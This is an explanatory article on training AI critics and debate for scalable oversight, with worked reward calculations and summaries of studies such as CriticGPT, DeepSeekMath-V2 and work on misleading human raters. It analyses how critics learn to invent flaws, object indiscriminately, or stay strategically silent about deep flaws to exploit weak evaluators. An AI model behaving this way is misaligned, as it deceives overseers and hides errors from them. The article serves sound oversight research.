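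*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, measures judges' performance with macro-F1. A reader of the online write-up objected that this measure favours judges who give more balanced verdicts. The concern is reasonable, because if half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40, although neither can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The team replied that this effect could explain only about one point of the gain for the larger Qwen pair. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which for verdicts on answers is the same as the acceptance gap, and the gains remained significant.

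The June 2026 update added three pairs on mathematics problems, bringing the total to eight, and the critic helped in five of the eight. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with a full debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer. In that case, the critic mostly undid the harm caused by letting the proposer argue unopposed.

### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps under two conditions. First, it must classify answers as correct or incorrect better than the judge does from the answer alone. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was slightly worse than the judge at this or less than one point better. In a follow-up that also supports this condition, the team replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with a model as strong as the critic, and the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge needed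 less help.

Second, the judge must check the critic's claims rather than only summarise them. The team had Claude Opus review transcripts of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked something out for itself. In the three pairs that benefited, it found such signs in 91% to 100% of the debates it reviewed. The gpt-oss judge showed them in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and the rate for the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. In one transcript, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly claimed that the code handled zero separately and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

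Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the team describes its explanation as a hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The team also hasn't had people check Claude Opus's reviews.

Evidence also suggests that the successful judges mostly trusted the critic. In the update, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They conclude that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping", despite instructions to verify. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain part of the drop. But a judge can write out its own derivation and still reach the critic's verdict.

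If so, these gains could occur even with a separation of zero, as with the selective critic described earlier. The larger Qwen critic objected to about 23% of answers, and roughly 85% of its objections were to wrong answers, so a judge could label answers well by upholding every objection. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to check whether the critic outperforms the judge on a small labelled sample before they rely on debate. That check is sensible when the critic stays fixed, but for training, developers also need to know how often the judge upholds the critic's false objections.

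These critics had no incentive to make false objections. The prompts described a collaborative review in which the critic could win by agreeing with a correct solution, and the team did not train any model on the judge's verdicts. The critics still objected to correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of all cases in the code experiments, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% for the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic can easily make a false account of how a program runs sound plausible to a judge that isn't running it, while a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

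The labels need checking too. In BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the team's automated review flagged problems in 646 of 1,140 tasks, including tests that rejected valid programs. A critic may correctly predict that a valid program will fail such a test, but it would be a mistake to label its objection to the program as true. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, a true separation of 0.5 will be measured as 0.4.

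### Confirmation bias in human evaluators

People can also give too much weight to what an AI system tells them. In *Confirmation Bias*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested 106 freelancers on 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Participants first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer.

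Participants who received the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those who did not were right 74% of the time, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who always agreed with it would have done at least as well. That person would have an acceptance gap of zero, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of an evaluator.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. The suggestions were also of mixed quality. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

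The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people each answered four questions after talking to a language model. Half of them first read model-written arguments for both possible answers. This half was more accurate than the other on questions where the model was wrong, but that result came from an exploratory analysis, and reading the arguments had no significant benefit overall.

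Both experiments tested whether non-experts believed answers, not objections. The same habit could still affect someone judging a critic with a good reputation. If she spends an afternoon checking the Lemma 19 objection and finds nothing against it, she may count that as confirmation, just as she would with a true objection. A realistic test should therefore give evaluators as much information about the critic's reliability as they will have during training.

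### Claims that nobody can check

Like a critic's track record, the test includes only claims that somebody could settle. The evaluator may be unable to verify some of them, as long as a specialist or a hidden test can. To estimate how well the evaluator would judge claims that nobody can check, developers have to extrapolate from its results on the hardest claims they can label.

A poor result is easier to extrapolate than a good one. If separation falls from 0.65 to 0.05 as claims get harder, as in the made-up table, it is unlikely to recover on claims that even the specialists can't judge. If it stays high at every level, developers have some reason for optimism, but the claims without labels may differ in more than difficulty. A flaw that someone could confirm can often be shown with a failing input or a single bad step, while one that nobody can confirm may depend on how all the steps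 of an argument relate to each other. An evaluator who is good at checking individual steps could pass the whole test and still be unable to judge a claim about the argument as a whole.

The test result applies only to the critic that wrote the objections, so developers need to repeat the test with new objections as training changes that critic.

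## Choosing what to reward the critic for

How training changes a critic depends on what earns it reward. The main options require different information and leave different openings for invented flaws:

| The critic earns reward when | What the developer must know | Inventions that can still earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Raters find its objections helpful | Only the ratings | Any that raters believe |
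| It names a flaw that somebody planted | Where the planted flaw is | Extra claims listed beside the planted flaw |
| The evaluator upholds its objection | Only the verdict | Any that the evaluator upholds |
| It correctly predicts whether the answer is sound | Whether the answer is sound | A false reason for rejecting a flawed answer |
| The policy's revised answer is correct | Whether the revised answer is correct | Any that leave a correct answer correct |

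### Helpfulness ratings and CriticGPT

OpenAI used human ratings to train CriticGPT, a code critic built from a GPT-4 model, in much the same way as it trained ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors compared several model-written critiques of each answer and rated their overall quality, and a reward model trained on these ratings supplied the critic's reward. OpenAI asked contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques, and to mark any that contained nitpicks or fake problems.

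These ratings can only penalise a fake problem if the contractor recognises it as fake. McAleese and colleagues warned that contractors might struggle to validate critiques that made obscure claims. The contractors were fairly experienced, with a median of five years of Python. When they wrote reviews themselves, they could run the code and typically took about 50 minutes. Even so, some clearly lacked knowledge that the task needed, for example of a particular Python library.

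On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the critique and reviewed the answer, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The difference suggests that the critic found many real problems, but part of it could come from reviewers believing false ones, since nobody had independently established which answers were flawed.

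In another experiment, the team did have an independent standard: test suites for programs written to solve difficult competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct program from a pair, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not find the bugs because it had only one attempt at problems so hard that producing solutions had taken many.

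### Planted bugs as an anchor

To give raters a firmer basis for judging critiques, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. Contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the team did not strictly enforce this. The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily see whether a critique mentioned it.

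Raters agreed more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. On unmodified code, which had no reference bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated evaluations, and the team suspects that this disagreement produced a worse reward model. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because two raters can believe the same invented flaw.

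A planted bug lets the grader verify only the claim that names it, and a critique may contain several claims. Suppose the critic gets a reward of 1 for naming the planted bug and loses c for each claim it makes. Adding a claim then raises the expected reward whenever the chance that it names the bug is greater than c. If c is 0, the critic does best to list everything that might be wrong. A grader who can recognise false claims can penalise only those. Otherwise the penalty has to apply to every claim, so a true objection about a bug that nobody planted lowers the reward as much as an invented one.

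McAleese and colleagues found this trade-off throughout the project. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, and models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones. To manage the trade-off, they generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest total of the reward model's score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage the critique highlighted. A larger bonus produced more comprehensive critiques with more spurious claims. The team did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out required a separate set of ratings for each one. CriticGPT still produced many more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than human reviewers did, and people working with the critic fell in between.

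Planting flaws lets developers reward a critic for naming deep flaws that its raters could never have found, because the person who plants a flaw knows it is there. But the critic then learns to look for the kinds of flaw that people plant. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT left out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Most of its training examples also contained a bug, so it had little practice in saying nothing about sound code.

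### Winning the verdict, with a penalty for exposure

Without planted flaws, a developer can reward the critic whenever the evaluator upholds its objection. This gives the critic no reason to concede that an answer is correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward. The critic rarely conceded late in training, even though it was prompted to confirm correct solutions.

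One way to restore a reason for restraint is to punish objections that turn out to be false. Suppose that an invented objection has a probability q of exposure, which costs the critic a penalty K. If it escapes exposure, the evaluator upholds it with probability a, for a reward of 1. Silence earns s. Inventing a flaw then pays whenever

(1 − q)a − qK > s

Economists use the same kind of calculation for crime. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1968 paper by Becker, who modelled an offender as weighing the gain from an offence against the probability and severity of punishment. A smaller chance of detection therefore requires a larger punishment.

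With a = 0.6 and s = 0, a penalty of 5 deters invention only if q is above about 0.11. If exposure happens one time in a hundred (q = 0.01), the penalty has to exceed 59. Rewarding the critic for silence helps a little. With s = 0.3 and a penalty of 5, the threshold for q falls to about 0.05, but the critic also gets the 0.3 when it says nothing about a flawed answer.

### Why the critic always objects or never does

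The inequality covers only invented objections, but an evaluator can also wrongly declare a genuine objection false. If genuine and invented objections look the same to her, they earn the same reward on average, so any penalty large enough to deter invented objections will also deter genuine ones.

Suppose the evaluator declares 5% of objections false and upholds 60% of the rest, regardless of whether the flaws are real. If the critic gains 1 for an upheld objection, loses K for one declared false, and gets nothing for any other objection or for silence, an objection is worth 0.57 − 0.05K on average. This is positive when K is below 11.4 and negative when it is above, so the critic does best to object to every answer at a penalty of 11 and to none at 12. No value of K gives it a reason to object only to flawed answers. If 200 of 1,000 answers contain a deep flaw, the smaller penalty produces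 1,000 objections that carry no information about which answers are flawed, and the larger one leaves all 200 flaws unreported.

Real training may stop short of either extreme. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so a critic may keep some of its old habits even though abandoning them would increase its reward. The result also applies separately to each kind of objection that the evaluator can recognise. If she is easier to persuade about topology than about algebra, the critic may learn to object to every topology proof and to no algebra proof. It could then appear discerning even though it would be choosing which proofs to criticise based on the evaluator's weaknesses.

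Silence is the more deceptive of the two outcomes. A critic that objects to everything is obviously unhelpful, but one that says nothing about deep flaws may still report shallow ones accurately, because the evaluator can check those. Its objections may all hold up, giving it an excellent record. A developer who takes its silence as evidence that an answer is sound will miss the deep flaws that nobody else could find.

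A penalty can separate genuine objections from invented ones only if the chance of being penalised depends on whether the objection is true. An executable test meets this condition for the claims it can check, and so does a specialist with enough time. If specialists check 2% of all objections at random and never make a mistake, then with a = 0.6 and s = 0, any penalty above 29.4 makes pure invention unprofitable, and genuine objections still earn 0.6 on average.

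But critics are often unsure whether an objection is true, and the size of the penalty determines how sure they need to be. With a penalty of 30, a critic gains by objecting whenever the claim has more than about a 2% chance of being true, so the penalty deters deliberate inventions but almost no wild guesses. A penalty of 60 raises the required chance to about 50%. A penalty of 300 raises it to about 90%, so a critic that is 70% sure of a fatal flaw in a long proof would keep quiet, even though most people would want to hear about it.

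### When checking stops paying

Agarwal and colleagues also analyse the incentives of the model that does the checking, which they call an auditor. It decides whether to send an answer for closer examination. It gains r_catch if the answer turns out to be bad and loses r_fp if the answer turns out to be good, and each audit costs it r_audit. If p is the share of good answers, auditing pays only when

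p < (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

With a gain of 1 for a catch, a loss of 0.5 for a false alarm and a loss of 0.1 for each audit (made-up values), the right-hand side is 0.6. An auditor that cannot tell good answers from bad should audit everything while fewer than 60% of answers are good, and nothing once more than 60% are. This result has the same all-or-nothing form, although here it is the auditor that cannot tell the answers apart. A better policy also weakens the incentive to audit it, and once auditing stops, the policy has less incentive to stay good. Under the paper's main assumptions, no pair of fixed choices, such as "always good" and "never audit", is stable.

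Their solution is a controller that changes the rewards during training according to how the two models behave. With Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, it reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with the best baseline and avoided the near-universal abstention they saw when they trained the solver alone. A controller of this kind needs an estimate of how often the auditor was right, so it can't correct the incentives for claims whose truth is never established.

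Training can teach a model to abstain regardless of the merits of its individual answers. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) studies language models that lose reward for errors and can decline to answer. If answering every question would lose reward on average, training can push a model towards refusing them all. Its average reward then rises towards zero, which looks like improvement on the training curve. Within ten training updates, models in the experiments stopped answering questions they could still solve. A critic that loses reward for false objections and earns nothing for silence faces very similar incentives, and a developer who watched only its average reward could miss that it had stopped objecting.

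The same paper shows that a common training step can cancel the penalty a developer chose. Many algorithms sample a group of responses to one prompt and scale each reward by the spread of rewards in that group. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are silent and earn 0, and one objects. After scaling, the objection affects training equally strongly whether it earned 1 or lost 60. With a = 0.6 and q = 0.01, a lone invented objection would win about 59 times for each time it was exposed, so training would strongly encourage it, although a penalty of 60 should have deterred it.

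*Abstention as an Action* addresses this by having the model state its confidence every time. The scoring rule used in training gives the best expected score to an honest probability, and the developer decides afterwards how much confidence to require. A critic trained this way would report the probability of a flaw in every answer instead of choosing between objecting and staying silent. Scoring that probability still requires knowing which answers were flawed.

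### Predicting the correct verdict

Developers who do know which answers are flawed can reward the critic for objecting to those and approving the others, which removes the incentive to object to everything. Kenton and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems with known final answers, using solutions from a model they kept fixed. The critic learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when its reward depended on whether its own verdict was correct. It improved only slowly when its reward depended on whether a weaker judge reached the correct verdict after reading its comments. The team suggests that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

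The two rewards are not directly comparable, but the experiment shows that a critic can learn to recognise wrong answers without learning to convince a weak judge that they are wrong. Neither reward depends on whether the critic's reasons are true, so a critic can reject a flawed answer for an invented reason and still receive the full reward.

This loophole became a practical problem for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, when it trained a critic of mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs for them. Experts then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The critic, which they call a verifier, listed the problems it found in a proof and predicted the expert's score. Its reward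 was

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

provided that it followed the required format. If it gave 0 to a perfect proof, it earned nothing, so inventing a fatal flaw in a sound proof did not pay. On a flawed proof, however, it could earn full reward by predicting the right score while citing errors that did not exist. A critic that scored the earlier 60-page proof 0 because of the invented Lemma 19 problem would have earned the maximum.

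Shao and colleagues responded by having experts rate the critic's analyses on whether the cited problems existed and justified the score. They trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. A correct score with a worthless justification would now earn almost no reward. The average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and it predicted expert scores as accurately as before.

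Those quality figures come from the meta-verifier, which also supplied part of the reward. Some of the increase could therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier rated more highly than an expert would. But the final system also did very well in tests that human experts marked, solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scoring 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the highest human score was 90. These results would have been hard to achieve if its training had relied mainly on invented errors.

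The second check depends on competition proofs being short enough for experts to check. If the meta-verifier cannot tell true objections about a difficult lemma from invented ones, multiplying by its rating does not favour the true ones, and it can encourage the critic to report no problems. Suppose the meta-verifier gives 0.5 to objections it can't follow and 1 to an analysis that reports no problems. If every proof is either perfect or fatally flawed, the critic gets a higher expected reward by approving a proof unless it is more than two-thirds sure of a flaw.

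The labels can fail in the same way. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human scoring with an automatic procedure. The critic analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the reported problems were real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed this vote, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a legitimate problem, the proof received a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements. But if the critic always missed a proof's flaw, or the meta-verifier always rejected it, the proof would be labelled 1, and a later critic would lose reward for reporting the flaw.

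Predicting a verdict and explaining it also require partly different abilities. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether somebody had tampered with code. On the 10% of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore may not bring out everything a model could say about a flaw.

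### Improving the revised answer

The remaining option is to judge criticism by its results. The policy answers a question, the critic comments, the policy revises its answer, and the critic earns reward if the revision is correct. Nobody has to decide whether the comment was true. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested three versions of this reward on school mathematics problems with known answers, with the policy held fixed so that only the critic changed.

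One version of the reward was 1 for a correct revision and 0 for an incorrect one. Another subtracted the correctness of the original answer, so the critic got 1 for fixing an error, −1 for causing one, and 0 if nothing changed. Under both, the critic learned not to spoil correct answers but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. Their similar effects are unsurprising, because the critic can't change the original answer, so the subtraction lowers the reward of every possible comment on that answer by the same amount.

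A third version of the reward gave the critic 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise. Critics became better at getting errors fixed, but they also increased the risk of correct answers being changed to wrong ones.

The same critic can object rarely or often depending on how it is rewarded and which policy receives its comments. Let p be the probability that the original answer is right. Suppose that approval leaves the answer unchanged, and that an objection leads the policy to fix 30% of wrong answers and spoil 30% of right ones. With the plain reward for correct revisions, objecting earns more on average than approving only if p is below 0.5. With the third version, it earns more whenever p is below about 0.83, because the critic loses only 0.2 for spoiling a right answer. If the policy fixes only 10% of wrong answers and still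 spoils 30% of right ones, the threshold under the plain reward falls to 0.25.

None of the three versions made critics reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. As training improved their judgement of one group, their judgement of the other got worse. Xi and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. In the first, the critic earned reward only for correctly judging the original answer. In the second, it earned reward for correct revisions plus a smaller amount for correct judgements, with a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic. They compared the result with two earlier methods, Retroformer and CTRL, which reward critics only for the outcome of the revision. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, a set of competition problems:

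| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Critic correctly judges the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Trained on example critiques only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Retroformer | 44.5% | 65.1% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The last column makes the weaker critics look better than they are. Of the original answers, 63.1% were wrong, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right that often. Retroformer's critic beat that by only two points, yet its comments still helped the policy. CTRL's poor judgement had been lowering accuracy by about four points: accuracy rose from 46.1% to 50.2% when the researchers told the system which original answers were wrong, so that the critic only had to comment on those.

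*ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to respond to criticism on scientific questions, also found that rewarding only the final solution gave a weak signal. A mild penalty for staying with a wrong answer improved correction, but a heavier one made models change their answers even when the criticism didn't justify it.

Rewarding the critic for correct revisions discourages invented flaws only indirectly. If a critic invents a problem in a correct proof and the policy responds by adding a harmless remark, the revision is still correct and the critic earns full reward. A critic can also earn 0 for identifying exactly what is wrong. If the Lemma 7 problem is fatal and the policy cannot find another proof, the revised proof will still be incorrect.

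Xi and colleagues' main experiments all used problems with known answers. For a 60-page proof that nobody can check, the developer would have to base the critic's reward on an evaluator's opinion of the revision instead of on whether the revision is correct. The critic would then earn reward for any objection, true or invented, that led the policy to write a proof the evaluator found more convincing.

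## Using the critic's objections in the policy's reward

An objection that the evaluator can check should lower the policy's reward only if the flaw is real. It is much harder to decide how objections she cannot settle in an afternoon, like the ones to Lemma 7 and Lemma 19, should affect the reward.

### Three rules for an objection that nobody can check

Suppose the evaluator would give an answer a reward of 1 if the critic said nothing. If the critic raises an objection she cannot check, she could believe it and give 0, ignore it and give 1, or subtract a fixed amount, say 0.3, and give 0.7.

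To learn to avoid deep flaws, the policy needs a positive acceptance gap between sound answers and deeply flawed ones. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward takes the place of the acceptance rate. Let o_s be the share of sound answers that draw an objection, o_f the share of deeply flawed answers that do, and d the amount each objection costs the policy. Then:

acceptance gap = (1 − d × o_s) − (1 − d × o_f) = d × (o_f − o_s)

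Believing objections means d = 1, and ignoring them means d = 0. The table compares a critic that objects to everything with the selective critic described earlier, which objects to 80% of deeply flawed answers and 5% of sound ones.

| Rule | Gap if the critic objects to everything | Gap with the selective critic |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | 0 | 0.75 |
| Ignore | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.3 | 0 | 0.225 |

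With a critic that always objects, o_f and o_s are both 1, so the gap is zero for any d. With the selective critic, believing its objections works best. But a critic that earns reward for upheld objections will tend to become less selective, which shrinks the gap. If it objected to 80% of sound answers too, the gap would be zero again.

The rules still differ in their effect on everything else the policy learns. If every answer to a question loses 0.3, subtracting has the same effect as ignoring for algorithms that compare the answers with each other. But if every answer drops to 0, the policy learns nothing from that question, even about shallow flaws the evaluator could have caught herself.

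### What training does when the gap is zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how training proceeds when the checker makes mistakes. They write J for the acceptance gap and p for the share of a policy's answers to a question that are bad. Under GRPO, a widely used algorithm of the comparing kind, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything that multiplies J is positive apart from the leading minus sign, so J alone determines the direction. If J is positive, bad answers die out, and a small J only makes this slower. If J is negative, bad answers take over. At zero, training doesn't push either way. The team deliberately corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J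 was negative.

The equation treats all bad answers alike, but a real evaluator catches some flaws and misses others. Suppose 50% of a policy's answers are sound, 30% have a shallow flaw and 20% have a deep one. The evaluator accepts 90% of the sound answers, 10% of those with a shallow flaw and 90% of those with a deep flaw. Her overall acceptance gap is large, at 0.48, and training will remove the shallow flaws. If the ratio of sound answers to deeply flawed ones stays the same, the share of answers with a deep flaw will rise from 20% to about 29%. Her acceptance rate will rise from 66% to 90%, but her acceptance gap on the remaining answers will be zero.

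The ratio may not stay the same, even though both kinds of answer earn equal reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a condition for accepted errors to grow as a share of all accepted answers, assuming a fixed checker that never rejects a correct answer. Let q be that share. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. The share q grows if and only if

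(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term, which the paper calls hack bias, is never negative. It arises because errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are among accepted answers.

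In the simplest case, with one possible answer of each kind, the more common of the two accepted answers gains on the other. If the policy is usually right, training can therefore make sound answers more dominant, even though the evaluator cannot recognise them. On very hard problems, where most plausible answers are wrong, the same process favours the errors. The results of the paper's simulations also depended on the starting point. When errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness improved. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

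The paper also reports training a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that was right about those two but wrong earlier in the sequence. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. When the training also used true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. The experiment made cheating unusually easy, because copying the hint took far less skill than doing the task.

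Errors that occur naturally can be much less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small code models for 400 steps, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred extra ones. Many programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and in the main experiment about 48% of these programs were actually wrong. Yet the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks than those trained on the extra tests. The share of reward going to programs that passed only the original tests did not grow in two model families and fell in a third. Training on either set improved the models, which suggests that even the weaker tests kept a positive acceptance gap overall. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

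The damage from a checker's error also depends on how reliably the error earns reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker wrongly accepted answers that met some trigger condition. One trigger, "python", made training collapse when it always worked. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, concludes that an error is exploitable only if the policy can reach its trigger. An evaluator who can't see deep flaws may therefore do limited damage while the policy makes such flaws only by accident, but much more once the policy finds a style of flawed answer that is nearly always accepted.

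### The push towards checkable answers

When the evaluator believes invented objections, this also affects which correct answers the policy learns to give. Suppose a policy can give either an advanced or a shallow answer to a question, and both are correct. The evaluator believes an objection to the advanced answer 60% of the time, because neither she nor anyone available to her can check that answer. She can check the shallow answer completely, and believes an objection to it only 5% of the time. If a believed objection reduces the reward from 1 to 0, the advanced answer receives 0.40 on average and the shallow one 0.95. If it reduced the reward by only 0.3, the averages would be 0.82 and 0.985, so the shallow answer would still receive more.

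The effect of even a moderate difference in reward compounds over training. If each round scaled the share of each kind of answer by its average reward, advanced answers would fall from half to 30% after one round and about 1% after five. An advanced answer with a deep flaw would earn the same 0.40 as a correct one, so the policy would learn to avoid difficult arguments without learning to tell good ones from bad.

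Whether this is a loss depends on what the shallow answer leaves out. If it proves the same theorem by a route that a reader can follow, the user is better off. Some developers deliberately train for answers that are easy to follow. In their debate training, Kenton and colleagues used a prompt to tell the policy that the judge may be less capable and to ask for reasoning that is "exceptionally legible".

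*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained models to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. It trained a "helpful" prover to convince the verifier with correct solutions and a "sneaky" prover to convince it with incorrect ones. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions eventually scored at least as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. When the verifier was so small that it used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow.

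Training for checkability can also make a model less accurate than training it only to be correct, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding this by first training a solver to be as accurate as possible, then training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. When Kenton and colleagues trained the policy without a critic and required the policy itself to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then declined faster than with free-form solutions. They suspect that the format took capacity away from the mathematics.

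The translator only helps if a checkable form exists. If the only known proof takes 60 pages of specialised argument, a policy under this pressure may prove an easier special case or make a claim vague enough to avoid objections. A developer might accept that for medical advice, where acting on a claim nobody can check could harm a user, but it would defeat the purpose of mathematical research, where the answers that are hardest to check are often the ones worth having.

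### The critic as a committed advocate

In an August 2026 post accompanying their paper, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that false objections may not matter. At deployment, they keep only the policy's first answer and discard the critic. They want that answer to have survived the strongest possible attack, so they compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case whatever the truth. They accept that the critic "may lie", and say the debate would still be working correctly if it did. They reason that a real flaw will probably make the attack more effective.

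Suppose sound answers survive objections at a rate S and flawed ones at a rate F. If a share x of the policy's answers are sound, its average reward is F + x × (S − F). Becoming more accurate raises this reward only if the acceptance gap, S − F, is positive. Even if the critic often invents flaws, greater accuracy still raises the reward as long as the gap stays positive.

How far lying shrinks the gap depends on the evaluator's separation. As before, let g and f be the rates at which she upholds genuine and fabricated objections. Suppose the critic objects to every answer. It names the real flaw in a share h of flawed answers and invents one the rest of the time. Sound answers then survive at a rate of 1 − f, and flawed ones at a rate of 1 − h × g − (1 − h) × f, so

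acceptance gap = h × (g − f)

The gap between the survival rates of sound and flawed answers is the critic's skill, h, multiplied by the evaluator's separation, g − f. With h = 0.7, g = 0.8 and f = 0.4, sound answers survive 60% of the time and flawed ones 32%, for a gap of 0.28. An equally skilled critic that stayed silent whenever it found no real flaw would produce a gap of 0.56. Lying halves the gap in this example, but the policy can still learn from the remaining gap. If separation is zero, the gap is zero however skilled the critic is. Separation can also be negative. If invented flaws are easier to follow than real ones in twenty pages of estimates, the evaluator might uphold 60% of the invented flaws and 50% of the real ones, and training would then favour flawed answers.

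DeepMind's experiments give mixed evidence on whether a misleading critic harms the policy. In one, the team weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it. The critic fabricated arithmetic errors and the judge accepted them, but the policy's accuracy improved about as much as it did without that instruction. However, in preliminary runs with no limit on the length of objections, the critic fooled the judge so successfully that accuracy collapsed. When a critic nearly always wins, the gap between the survival rates of sound and flawed answers has to be small. If only 5% of sound answers survive, for example, it cannot be more than 0.05. The team sees the critic's advantage as partly intended, because it forces the policy to produce an overwhelmingly convincing answer, but concedes that the behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence".

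These results all come from competition mathematics, where the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone. The advocate argument is plausible there because a true objection can point to something the judge can confirm. It is much less reassuring for the 60-page proof.

Another difficulty with discarding the critic is that, in these experiments, a single model played both roles and updated the same parameters from both. The developer can throw away the critic's text, but the deployed policy is still the model that earned reward for winning with false objections. Kenton and colleagues worry that reward hacking in training could generalise into broader misbehaviour, and the same concern seems to apply to rewarding a critic for lying. The experiments did not test whether the habit of lying carries over to the policy's role. Separate models would avoid the shared parameters but would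 need twice the memory.

### Early evidence from human raters

Concern that training might produce persuasive errors predates these debate experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, with rewards that tracked correctness imperfectly. The models became better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained other models with the true reward, based only on whether an answer was right or a program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval barely rose and sometimes fell. On the story questions, these models' explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators chose "unsure". Wen and colleagues concluded that models had learned from the flawed reward to exploit human weaknesses.

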